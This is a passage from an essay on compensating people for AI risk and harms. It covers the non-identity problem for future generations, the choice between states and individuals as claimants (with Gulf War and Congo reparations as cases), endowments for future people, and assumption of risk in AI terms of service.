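Children who are alive now have the same kind of claim as adults. If an AI system blinds a girl at fifteen, she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. The same would be true of a baby who is in the womb now and is blinded later. A child born in 2060 is a harder case. Suppose he is the girl's son, born when she is 42.

A person's claim to compensation doesn't fail just because he wasn't born when the harmful act took place. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, points out that someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later. The child has rights by the time the trap closes, even though she had none when the owner set it. By the same reasoning, a company that abandons a dangerous system on a server in 2026 can wrong someone not yet born whom the system injures in 2065.

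The difficulty is that the development of AI also affects who is born.

### Parfit's Risky Policy

Parfit imagines a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so he made them worse off.

In the other case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both safe for two centuries. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, but then causes a similar catastrophe. By changing how people live, it also changes whom they marry and when they conceive children. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. After two centuries, Parfit thinks, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. The non-identity problem is that the Risky Policy wasn't worse for its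 victims, because they have lives worth living and would otherwise never have existed.

Small events can change who is born. A British miners' strike in 1974 made television close down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies. The year 2060 is only 34 years away, but if AI changes where people work, what they earn and how they meet, most of the children born that year probably would not have existed without it.

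Courts have faced a version of the problem in "wrongful life" cases. A child with a serious inherited disorder sues the doctors who failed to warn the parents of the risk. But if the doctors had warned them, the parents would have had a different child or none. Most courts have rejected these claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, because negligence law requires that the claimant was made worse off by the negligence.

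Parfit doesn't conclude that the Risky Policy is fine. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would result in 1,000 fewer children a year being born with a disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different, healthy children are born. He is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. He reasons that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who might have lived instead, even though this is worse for nobody.

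Parfit holds that an act can be wrong even if it has no victim. If he is right, we can blame companies for ruining the future, but we still don't know whom to compensate, because compensation needs a victim. The people who might have lived instead don't exist, and the people who do exist have lost nothing by Parfit's reckoning.

### If there is nobody left

If AI kills everyone in 2045, a 27-year-old woman dies and the son she would have had is never born. She loses most of her life, but it's much less clear that he loses anything.

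Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, which Torres favours, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so if everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity's end would not be bad. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because it ends art, science, and all the happiness that later people would have had. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better, though most of them still condemn killing people to get there.

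Further-loss views mostly don't give the son a complaint. On these views, the universe would contain less of value without people like him, but that doesn't mean someone has wronged him. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, similarly argues from Scanlon's contractualism that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people who exist.

Giving possible people claims would also have absurd consequences for a fund. Torres mentions the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years. If each of them had a claim to $25,000 for a 1% risk of never existing, everyone now alive would together hold about 1/60,000 of the total value of claims.

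If there are no future generations, that can still be a loss to people alive now. Torres argues that people who knew they were the last generation might suffer a despair that other catastrophes don't cause. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks much of what we value depends on other people coming after us. If the girl wants children and grandchildren, a fund could count losing that future as part of her claim.

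This also affects what her son can claim if everyone survives. An extinction in 2045 would have prevented his birth rather than killed him, so he has no claim for the extinction risk his mother faced before he was conceived. If companies still endanger people in 2061, he can claim for that like any other one-year-old.

### A damaged life worth living

Now suppose that humanity survives to 2060. If AI has gone well, the son is healthy and has no injury to complain about.

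Philosophers disagree about the case of a lasting disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose reckless companies release a system that wrecks much of the world economy in 2045. A boy born afterward grows up on $4,000 a year, where a basic diet, housing and medicine cost $6,000. He is often hungry, but he is glad to be alive. If the companies had been careful, other children would have grown up there on $20,000 a year, and he would never have existed.

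If compensation means restoring someone to the position he would otherwise have been in, a person who would not otherwise have existed gets nothing. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices don't wrong the people they create. He thinks we feel otherwise because a poor life is usually a sign that somebody made it worse, and we forget that nobody did in these cases. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have had this difference clearly in mind for decades and still think the choices are wrong.

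James Woodward argues that someone can violate a person's rights without making that person worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man named Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still treated him unjustly.

Smith might deserve some money for the insult, though hardly for missing the flight. The son could similarly deserve something because the companies disregarded his rights, but this argument gives us no reason to make up the missing $16,000. Parfit objects that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right. David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born doesn't waive it.

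If future people have a right not to be born into bad conditions, a mother who has a son knowing that he will be hungry violates it too. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the AI companies exploited future people and the mother didn't. The companies took profits and left the danger to others, while she had no better conditions to offer. That would be a reason to make the companies give up their profits, regardless of how much her son lost.

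Rahul Kumar bases future people's complaint on how people should treat one another. In his view, a developer owes future people reasonable precautions, and one who fails to take them wrongs whoever later suffers as a result, even if that person would not otherwise exist. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* also appeals to claims that people have on each other, which don't depend on whether the overall result is worse.

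Kumar's argument explains blame better than it sets a payment. If the missing precaution was a safety test, running it would have meant that somebody else was born instead of the son. But suppose the precautions the developers owed included setting aside money for survivors. The son could then demand what he would have received from that reserve, because paying him in 2065 can't undo his birth.

Caspar Hare treats "the people alive in 2060" as a description rather than as particular people. Because of the companies' recklessness, whoever fits that description is worse off than whoever would have fitted it otherwise. This is a good reason for companies to be careful and perhaps to put money aside, but a weaker basis for a personal complaint. Suppose a landlord lets a flat rot, so the rent falls and a poor man can afford it. "The tenant" is worse off than "the tenant" would have been, but the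 poor man would otherwise have had no flat.

### Falling below a threshold

Lukas Meyer and others change the definition of harm. On their view, you can harm a person by causing him to exist below some minimum standard of living, even though he would not otherwise exist. You must also have failed to keep the harm as small as you could. (Seana Shiffrin also thinks that something can harm a person while benefiting him overall.)

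This supports compensation and suggests an amount. If the minimum is the cost of basic needs, the son should get $2,000 a year, enough to raise him from $4,000 to $6,000. But the amount depends heavily on the minimum:

- If it is the average output per person in 2026, about $14,500, he should get about $10,500 a year.
- If it is the average income of people alive at the same time as him, and they are all equally poor, he should get nothing.

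The last result is hard to accept, because a company could avoid paying by ruining everyone. Basic needs are a better standard, since people will need food and medicine in 2060 whatever their neighbours have.

A threshold alone leaves out some obvious harms. If a thief steals a rich man's convertible, the owner still has plenty, but the thief has harmed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a combined test, under which an act harms someone if it leaves him either below the threshold or worse off than he would have been. Its *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* add that the comparison with how he would have been still sets compensation when identity isn't in question and the victim stays above the threshold.

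The combined test would treat the girl and her son very differently. Suppose she also falls from $20,000 to $4,000 a year. Her loss is $16,000, because she existed before the disaster, while his is $2,000, even though they live in the same house and eat the same food. Parfit's medical programmes suggest that this difference shouldn't matter, and many people would find it unfair. But if we pay the son $16,000, we have to explain why he is entitled to a standard of living he could never have had.

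### The odds of being born

Melinda Roberts thinks a man conceived after AI companies acted carelessly in 2026 could have existed even if they had been careful. The laws of physics allowed the companies to be careful and his parents to conceive him at exactly the same moment. That combination was extremely unlikely, but in 2026 his existence was extremely unlikely whatever the companies did.

Suppose a person's chance of existing was one in a trillion under either a careful policy or a reckless one. If he existed, he would live on $20,000 a year under the careful policy and $4,000 under the reckless one, so the reckless policy gave him worse prospects. Roberts uses this argument to explain why such choices are wrong, but it might also support paying him the full $16,000-a-year difference.

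A lottery shows why the argument may not extend that far. Suppose the organisers cut the prize from $20,000 to $4,000, and this also changes the time of the draw. Every ticket holder now has worse prospects. But the woman who wins would almost certainly have won nothing if the draw had been held at the original time. She can complain that the cut made her ticket worse, but it's hard to see how she lost $16,000.

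If we instead compensate the son for his prospects as they stood in 2026, he gets one-trillionth of $16,000 for each year of his life. A vast number of other possible children had the same prospects, and almost none of them will ever exist to collect compensation.

### Wrongs after birth

The son has a stronger claim if someone wrongs him after he is born. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract. On some views, that might excuse the couple, but it does not excuse the slave's owner for refusing to free the child or pay for its work.

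*Compensation for Historic Injustices* (Cohen 2009) discusses Bernard Boxill and George Sher's argument that wrongdoers owe their victims reparation, and that failing to pay it is a further wrong. A later failure to pay can harm descendants who already exist by then, even if they would not have existed without the original injustice.

Suppose AI companies owed a girl $25,000 in 2026 for a 1% risk of death and never paid. With interest at 3% a year above inflation, the debt is about $68,000 by 2060, when her son is born. If the companies had paid it just after his birth, she would have spent, say, a quarter of it on raising him. Paying then wouldn't have affected whether he existed, so their failure to pay costs him about $17,000.

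The companies could prevent that loss by paying his mother promptly. If they don't, and he grows up without the money, he can claim for his own loss. If a fund gives him $17,000, it would need to account for that when paying his mother, so that it doesn't pay for the same loss twice. If she dies unpaid, he could also inherit her claim. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for an inherited claim, because it passes to her heirs whoever they turn out to be.

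This argument works only if the companies owed something to people who were already alive. If they had paid everyone in full in 2026, her son would have no claim of this kind. The argument might also give little support to the claim of a child whose parents would have spent the money on themselves. Separately, a company that could repair the damage in 2061 but refuses might be wronging every child alive then.

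A community can also outlast the people in it. Azerbaijan will probably still exist in 2060 whoever is born there, and the political theorist Edward Page has suggested treating such groups as victims in their own right. This could support compensating the country, but it doesn't by itself entitle the son to any of the money.

| Basis of the complaint | Does it support compensation for the son? | How much? |
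|---|---|---|
| He is worse off than he would have been | No | Nothing |
| The companies violated his rights (Woodward) | Yes | Something for the violation, but not necessarily his lost income |
| The companies failed to take precautions (Kumar) | Mainly blame, unless they owed survivors a reserve | Whatever the reserve would have paid him |
| "The people alive in 2060" are worse off (Hare) | Only as a reason to provide for whoever exists | No personal amount |
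| He is below a threshold (Meyer) | Yes | $2,000 a year if the threshold is basic needs |
| His prospects were worse (Roberts) | Perhaps | $16,000 a year, or almost nothing |
| His community is worse off (Page) | Only through the community | Whatever the community gives him |
| The companies failed to pay after his birth (Boxill and Sher) | Yes | What the delay cost him, here $17,000 |

### A fair share instead of compensation

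Axel Gosseries avoids the problem by separating justice from harm. Unruh (2024) explains in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?* that Gosseries thinks we can owe future people a fair distribution of benefits and burdens even if we haven't harmed them. The son could then demand a fair share of what the world has left without proving that anybody made him worse off.

But the cause of his poverty would no longer matter much. If a natural pandemic had wrecked the economy, he would be owed the same share, and AI companies would have no more duty to provide it than equally rich companies in other industries.

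Unruh thinks the cause of a harm may affect what people owe. Suppose two worlds face equally harmful climate change that would cost the same to stop, but it is natural in one and caused by people in the other. It isn't obvious that people have the same duties in both. Unruh also notes that institutions can stay responsible for longer than a human lifetime. An AI company that still exists in 2060 is the same company that took the risk, so it can hardly claim that an earlier generation owes the debt.

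Separating justice from harm also doesn't remove the non-identity problem. Unruh compares a policy that endangers people within this century with one that endangers strangers living more than a hundred years from now. Both may be unjust, but if only the first makes anybody worse off, there is an extra reason against it. A fund that can't pay everyone might therefore have an extra reason to pay the girl before her descendants.

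### If later people are richer

The son may not need the money. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it will nearly double by 2060. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy could double every year, or even every month, after human-level AI arrives. Holding back money from the girl in 2026 for people in 2060 might then transfer it from poorer people to richer ones.

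John Rawls's principle of just savings gives some support to this objection. He thought each generation must save enough for its successors to establish and maintain just institutions. After that, it should leave them at least as much as it received, but it has no duty to keep making them richer.

Rawls and Parfit both reject the view that people matter less because they live later. A hungry child in 2060 matters as much as a hungry child today, though an extra $100 would do less good for a rich child than for a hungry one.

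Being rich doesn't normally cancel a debt. The owner of the stolen convertible should get it back, however many other cars he has. But the son doesn't have an ordinary claim to restoration. If his claim depends on falling below a threshold, wealth defeats it, because a rich child isn't below the threshold.

We don't know whether a person not yet born will be rich. Suppose he has a 90% chance of an income of $100,000 a year and a 10% chance of $4,000. His expected income is a comfortable $90,400, but he won't have that income in either case. Average world income may also hide inequality. If a few families own the AI companies, the world's income could grow tenfold while his own family stays poor.

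The objection is a good reason not to promise every future child the same payment, but a weaker reason not to provide for a disaster. The companies' shareholders are mostly much richer than the girl, so charging them need not take anything from the poor. If they keep the money, much of it will go to their heirs, who may also be rich.

### Endowments and shares at birth

A fund could divide its money between people alive now and an endowment for people born later. Suppose it put the $75 billion from selling 5% of Anthropic into an endowment that grew by 3% a year after inflation. By 2060 the endowment would hold about $205 billion. The fund could then spend 3% of that each year without using up the principal, which would give each newborn about $49 if 125 million children were born each year. If the fund instead paid everyone now, each person would get $9.

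The comparison overstates the endowment's advantage, because the girl could also invest her $9. At the same rate, she would have about $25 by 2060. The endowment can pay each newborn more than that mainly because it pays nothing to anyone born before 2060.

Another design gives every person an equal share of a fund at birth. The holder can collect dividends but can't sell the share, which lapses at death. If people could sell their shares, the first generation might sell them all and leave later children with nothing. With $700 billion of AI company stock and 8.3 billion people, each share would be worth about $84. If the population rose to 10 billion and the fund didn't grow, each share would fall to $70, so existing holders would bear part of the cost of including people born later.

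If people received shares at birth, they would get the same shares whether the future was rich or ruined. An endowment could instead save most of its money for disasters and make up the difference when people couldn't afford basic needs. This would suit the threshold view best. The endowment would also need safeguards against its own ruin, because if it held only shares in AI companies, they might become worthless in the same disaster that left children hungry. Some of the endowment might have to be stored food, medical supplies and equipment for making vaccines.

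Money held in an account for people not yet born would be no help after an extinction. For that danger, spending the money on prevention is worth more to them, provided that the prevention works.

The non-identity problem also complicates endowments. As Unruh points out, if a policy can't harm people who owe their existence to it, it seems that a good policy can't benefit them either. Setting up the endowment in 2026 will change who is born. But the payment itself can benefit the son in the ordinary way, because he will already exist when he receives the $49 and would not have it otherwise.

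### Who could act for them

Some philosophers hold that having a right means being able to enforce or waive it. On this "will theory", people who won't be born for decades can't have rights against us, because they can never control what we do. The rival "interest theory" requires only that a right protect its holder's interests. That fits ordinary practice better, since a newborn can own property even though someone else has to manage it.

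The son would need somebody to manage his claim before he was born. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions trustees and public offices for future generations among the proposals for protecting people who can't yet take part in politics. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into the general ombudsman's office a few years later.

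An endowment for people not yet born would need strong protection, because living people would always have a reason to spend it and only they can vote in the next election. Trustees could hold legal title to the money, with fixed rules about when they may spend it and a right to sue anyone who takes it. Governments might still change the law, so it would be safer to spread the assets across several countries.

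The trustees would also need a rule for choosing between present and future emergencies. In 2045 the girl might be starving while the endowment held billions for children not yet conceived. Refusing her would be cruel, and if she died, her son would never be born. But if every emergency justified a withdrawal, the endowment might be empty by 2060. A reasonable rule might let the trustees spend money to meet living people's basic needs and require them to rebuild the endowment when conditions improved.

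## Individuals, states or communities as claimants

Trustees for people not yet born would manage claims that belong to somebody else, as governments often do for living people. It therefore helps to separate who has been wronged, who may press the claim and who gets the money. If an American AI system blinded the girl, she would be the person wronged. Her parents or the Azerbaijani government might press the claim, and a court might send the money to her, to the government or to a hospital in her district. Any of these might be sensible, but the government wouldn't own the money just because it pressed her claim.

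### Who would lose what

The simplest argument for treating individuals as the claimants is that they are the ones who would die. A state such as Azerbaijan has no life to lose apart from the lives of its people. The girl's claim is also supported by rights against imposed risk, which belong to individual people.

States are better at bargaining than individuals. An eight-year-old can't negotiate with a company worth $1.5 trillion, and no company could negotiate separately with 8.3 billion people. A state can also lose self-government. If a few foreign companies controlled systems that Azerbaijan's banks, army and power stations depended on, the country's parliament might have little left to decide.

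That sort of loss is real but hard to prove or price. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sought damages from Uganda for the harm its invasion had done to the whole Congolese economy. In *Armed Activities* (2022), the International Court of Justice awarded nothing for this harm because Congo hadn't shown a sufficiently direct and certain causal link or given even a rough basis for an estimate. Lost self-government would be even harder to measure. Where a ruler already ignores the public, the ruler may also lose more self-government than the girl does.

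A community can lose things that none of its members owns. Suppose an AI-designed virus kills half of a language's 2,000 speakers, including most of its teachers. A fund could compensate each survivor for dead relatives and lost income, and the language might still die out with their grandchildren. If everyone leaves a town after a cyberattack, its school might never reopen, even if each household gets its savings back. One way to identify a community's claim is to imagine fully compensating every member for their own losses and ask what is still missing.

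Under this test, communities have a stronger claim if a disaster leaves survivors than if it causes extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to speak their language or miss it.

### When a state takes up a citizen's claim

If a foreign state wrongfully injures someone, that person's government can treat the injury as its own and demand redress. Lawyers call this diplomatic protection. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel wrote in 1758 that anyone who mistreats a citizen indirectly injures the state, and an international court took a similar view in 1924. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) calls this idea "a fiction", though it was useful when individuals had no rights of their own in international law.

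The fiction can disadvantage the injured person. A government has a right, but no duty, under international law to bring the claim, and it may drop the claim for unrelated political reasons. Azerbaijan could give up the girl's claim in return for better terms in a trade deal, and she would have no remedy under international law.

On the traditional view, the government could also keep the money. Edwin Parker, the umpire of a German-American claims commission, wrote that a government had complete control over an award and could even return it to the country that paid. But he also said that an award won for a named citizen really belonged to that citizen, and he doubted that any government had refused to hand one over, except in cases of fraud or mistake. When governments settle many claims at once for a lump sum, each claimant usually gets considerably less than he claimed, according to the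 International Law Commission. It recommends that governments consult the injured people and pass on what they receive, minus reasonable costs, but concedes that this probably isn't settled practice.

Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in Congo for 32 years when its government detained him for a total of 72 days and expelled him in January 1996. Guinea sued on his behalf and asked for more than $10 million, mostly for lost earnings and the lost value of his companies. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2012), the International Court of Justice awarded $85,000 for his suffering and damaged reputation and $10,000 for his belongings.

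The court awarded this $95,000 to Guinea, but said it was meant to repair Diallo's own injury. Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade went further in a separate opinion (ICJ 2012), writing that the right to reparation belonged to Diallo and not to a state. However, the court didn't order Guinea to give Diallo the money, and the award came sixteen years after his expulsion.

The person already injured by an AI system could hope for similar treatment, as one identifiable victim with a measurable loss. The girl's claim for exposure is less promising, because some ten million other Azerbaijanis have much the same claim and their government would probably settle all the claims for a single sum. Azerbaijan would also have to show that the United States had done something wrong, such as failing to regulate its companies. The subscriber couldn't use diplomatic protection against an American company, because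 it works only against foreign states.

The law now recognises more kinds of victim than it did in 1924. When the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about climate change, it listed states separately from "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations", as quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). But in the passage on compensation quoted in UNRIC's *Climate*, the court refers to full reparation to "the injured states".

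### The Gulf War commission

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations set up a Compensation Commission and financed it from Iraq's oil revenue. According to the UNCC's *The Claims*, it received about 2.69 million claims for $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion on 1.5 million of them. Nearly a hundred governments submitted claims, but the commission sorted these by who had suffered the loss:

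- Category A was for people who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait.
- Category B was for people who suffered a serious injury or lost a spouse, child or parent.
- Categories C and D were for individuals' other losses, below and above $100,000.
- Category E was for companies.
- Category F was for governments and international organisations, and included environmental damage.

The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) expected its awards to far exceed the money it had at any one time. The UNCC's *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanisms* explains that every successful claimant in the first three categories therefore got up to $2,500 before companies or governments got anything. Claims for death and serious injury were fixed at $2,500 for an individual and up to $10,000 for a family, according to the UNCC's *Category B*. These sums are very small for a death, but fixing them let the commission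 finish deciding those claims by December 1995 and pay them in full within another year.

The money still went through governments, which had to account for it. Under the rules in the UNCC's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities*, a government had six months to pay its claimants and another three to report what it had paid. From 2003 it also had to supply audit certificates. It could keep no more than 1.5% of the smaller individual awards to cover its costs, and had to return any money it hadn't distributed within a year. If it failed to report or to return the money, the commission could suspend later payments to it.

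That threat works only if there are later payments, so a fund that sold its AI shares would do better to pay each government in instalments than in a single sum.

### Equal shares for states

If states were the real owners of the claims, the natural division might be one equal share each, like votes in the UN General Assembly, but the results would be bizarre. Suppose the $350 billion a year that Senator Sanders's fund might pay out were divided equally among 193 states. Each would get about $1.8 billion a year. The table compares this with an equal share for every person, about $42.

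| Country | Population | Per person, if states share equally | Country's total, if people share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $181,000 | $420,000 |
| Azerbaijan | 10.4 million | $174 | $440 million |
| United States | 341 million | $5.32 | $14.4 billion |
| India | 1.47 billion | $1.23 | $62 billion |

Equal shares for states would raise the girl's compensation from $42 to $174. But a girl in India who faces the same danger would get $1.23, and someone in Tuvalu would get about 147,000 times as much. A country could also double its people's compensation by splitting in two.

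A compromise doesn't help much. Even if only 1% of the money went to states in equal shares and the other 99% went to people, a Tuvaluan would get about $1,850 and an Indian about $42.

The best defence of paying small countries more per person is that some collective losses don't shrink with the population. Recording a language and training teachers for it may cost nearly as much for 10,000 speakers as for a million. But that is a reason to fund this work wherever the language is spoken, rather than to pay small countries more. If every state received an equal share, India would have one share to cover hundreds of languages.

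Congo is dividing compensation equally among four provinces that suffered under Ugandan occupation. Radio Okapi's *RDC : une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026) reports that each will get $30 million for public projects, although Ituri has several times as many people as Bas-Uélé. According to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026), communities must present concrete projects before the money is released. This requirement should at least make it easier to check what each province bought.

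### When governments keep the money

That money comes from the case in which Congo failed to get damages for its economy. The court did award Congo $325 million in 2022: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The court welcomed Congo's promise that a special fund, FRIVAO, would distribute the compensation fairly to victims, but didn't supervise the fund. Avocats Sans Frontières (ASF), a group of lawyers, pointed out that by awarding one global sum the court had left Congo the difficult task of dividing it fairly.

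By July 2026 Uganda had paid $260 million. Justice Info's *Chaos and corruption* describes how victims were compensated in Kisangani, where Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought for six days in 2000. The fund's first managers certified 3,163 victims and paid 108 of them between $250 and $1,000. A new justice minister, Constant Mutamba, then agreed with local politicians on a flat $2,000 each, which about 14,000 people received. Those payments total about $28 million, or 11% of what Uganda had paid.

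The government also withheld 18% of each instalment for damage to natural resources. This wasn't obviously improper, since $60 million is about 18% of the court's award. But Justice Info's *FRIVAO* reports that the national electricity company got $9 million of this money, and that only $141,000 could be traced to cables and other equipment. Another $1.7 million was meant for roads, but neither the fund nor the victims could find any that had been repaired. The decree that created the fund provided for an oversight committee, which never functioned.

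In September 2026 Congo's highest court sentenced Mutamba to ten years in prison for embezzlement and the fund's former coordinator to seven, as Radio Okapi's *Affaire FRIVAO : Constant Mutamba condamné à 10 ans de prison pour détournement* (2026) reports. In an earlier case, prosecutors had accused Mutamba of taking $19.9 million of the same compensation. According to DW, he denied it and called himself the victim of a political plot.

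If governments collect compensation for AI risk, the clearest sign that they are not passing it on will be a gap between what they receive and what people say they were paid. An auditor could check for this by telephoning a random sample of the listed recipients.

A sample of the list won't reveal who was left off it. One woman in Kisangani told Justice Info that the first team had rejected people who reported trauma and violence. Orphans struggled to pay for the paperwork they needed to claim for their parents. A government in conflict with a minority could fail to register the minority's members, and stateless people have no government to register them. To find who was missing, an auditor would have to compare the payments in each district with an independent estimate of its population. For the Gulf War claims, three UN organisations, including the agencies for refugees and for Palestinians,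 filed for people who had no government able to do so. The law commission's articles likewise make an exception allowing states to protect refugees and stateless people who aren't their nationals.

Lists of victims can also grow too long. The number of registered victims in Kisangani rose from about 3,000 to over 17,000 after the president sent an early payment of $150 each. A victims' leader says that sceptics then came forward. Others alleged that officials approved false victims for a cut of the money, but Justice Info couldn't confirm this. This would be less of a problem if people were claiming for exposure to extinction risk, because everyone has that claim. A fund would only need to check that a person exists and hasn't already been paid, though governments would still be tempted to invent people.

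### Paying a group and its members

If a fund accepts claims from groups as well as individuals, it may pay twice for one loss. Suppose a cyberattack destroys the equipment in a village clinic that serves 200 people. The fund gives the village $100,000 to replace it and also gives each villager $500 for the loss of the clinic, so it spends $200,000 on a $100,000 loss. If the villagers had to travel to the city for treatment until the clinic reopened, their bus fares would be a separate loss, and the fund could pay for those too.

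In the Congo case, the court avoided compensating the same harm twice. Congo asked for $25 million for a reconciliation fund for two ethnic groups, the Hema and the Lendu. The court refused because its awards for people and property already covered the material damage from their conflict. It also refused $100 million for Congo's non-material harm, which it considered part of the sums it had already awarded. A fund for AI risk could avoid double compensation by requiring each group to list the losses it claims and checking that list against its members' claims.

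Groups may also have the wrong representatives. The girl belongs to a village, a nation, a language group and perhaps a religion, and the leaders of each could claim to speak for her. In Kisangani, $200,000 of collective compensation went to a provincial assembly that didn't exist during the war. The national conservation institute got $4 million for a damaged zoo, although it had estimated its losses at $767,564.

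Cash can't buy everything that people need. Zacharie, a 71-year-old who lost an oil mill, a soap factory and a school, refused to register for his $2,000 and said he would rather see money go to electricity, farming and hospitals. But a woman named Rachel and four relatives pooled their payments, bought land, built a house and started a pig and poultry farm. Individuals can combine their money, whereas they can't easily turn a badly run group project, such as a zoo, into cash. This is a good reason to pay individuals by default and to require groups to show what they would buy that their members couldn't.

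### Paying people directly

A fund could pay individuals directly and use states as guarantors. States where AI developers are based would promise to cover any payments their companies missed. Each claimant's government would negotiate for her and confirm that she exists, but it couldn't waive her claim or hold her money. If its officials stole from her anyway, it would owe her what they took.

| Arrangement | What protects the girl | How it could fail her |
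|---|---|---|
| One payment to each government | Her government's honesty | Officials keep the money |
| Instalments to governments, with audits | The threat of losing the next instalment | Her name isn't on the list |
| Payment to a community | Neighbours can see what the money bought | Local leaders choose badly or favour their friends |
| Direct payment, with states as guarantors | No official handles her money | Her government blocks or taxes the payment |
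| Shares in her own name | She owns an asset as well as an income | She sells it too cheaply |

Small direct payments would be expensive to deliver. If the fund allowed the same 1.5% for costs as the Gulf War commission, it could spend only 63 cents on delivering $42 to a remote village. It might do better to pay $210 every five years, which would allow $3.15 for delivery.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of redistributing wealth from AI by how much say they give people over the companies and machines that produce it. A cash income gives the least, a state-run wealth fund gives somewhat more, and personally owned capital gives still more. The worry about cash is that a state might stop paying once it no longer needed its people's work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially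 the elderly. However, the elderly can vote in the countries that support them.

Ownership also carries risks. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, and Yelizarova describes how people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this, but it would also stop a family like Rachel's from selling theirs to buy a farm.

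An eight-year-old also needs someone to hold her money. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians keeps children's dividends in trust until the children are adults, and often requires training in personal finance before paying them out. A fund could do the same for the girl, and for anyone whose government blocked the payments. It would need to hold unclaimed money longer than the Gulf War commission, which stopped paying claimants who hadn't been found by September 30, 2006. Otherwise a government could defeat the girl's claim by making her hard to find until the deadline passed.

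## Users, employees and investors who accepted the risk

A fund that pays people directly still has to decide how to treat AI subscribers and the engineers who build AI, because both seem to have accepted the risk. Courts have long held that someone who freely takes a known risk can't claim compensation for the resulting harm, a rule American lawyers call assumption of risk.

In the 1920s a man named Murphy stepped onto the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made people fall over, and broke his kneecap. New York's highest court rejected his claim in 1929, in an opinion by its chief judge, Benjamin Cardozo. Murphy knew about the risk because he had watched other people fall, and he could easily have stayed off the belt. A fall was also the particular risk he had accepted, so he might have won if the belt had given him an electric shock.

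Nobody can avoid an AI-caused extinction by not using AI. A subscriber who cancels is still as likely to be killed by AI as before.

Someone can accept a risk willingly even if they couldn't have refused it. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. He stays willingly, although he couldn't leave. Similarly, an engineer might think a 90% chance of curing most diseases with AI is worth a 10% chance of death. That engineer could sign away any claim to compensation. But a fund should ask for the signature, because being unable to avoid a risk is no evidence of accepting it.

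### Users and their terms of service

Subscribers have accepted some risks. AI companies warn that chatbots make mistakes, so someone who files a tax return on a chatbot's advice without checking it has a weak claim to compensation if they are fined.

Terms of service, the contract that users accept when they sign up, typically warn that answers may be wrong, forbid certain uses and limit what the company will pay. They say little about catastrophe. Suppose a company added a line saying that AI might kill everyone and that the user accepts this risk. A user who read it would know about the risk but still couldn't avoid it by declining the terms.

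OpenAI has already used its terms to defend itself in court. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in August 2025 over the teenager's suicide. OpenAI argued that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm (Futurism). It also relied on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

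OpenAI's argument is about fault rather than consent. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm is not a warning that the chatbot might make a suicidal person worse, so someone who breaks the rule hasn't thereby accepted that danger. A teenager in a crisis is also in a poor position to accept anything freely.

Courts don't always enforce a waiver, even a signed one. In 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital patient had signed on admission, partly because a sick man had no real power to bargain over it. AI companies could reply that nobody has to use a chatbot the way a sick person has to use a hospital.

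It's unclear how far courts will accept OpenAI's defence, and plaintiffs keep filing suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three new suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

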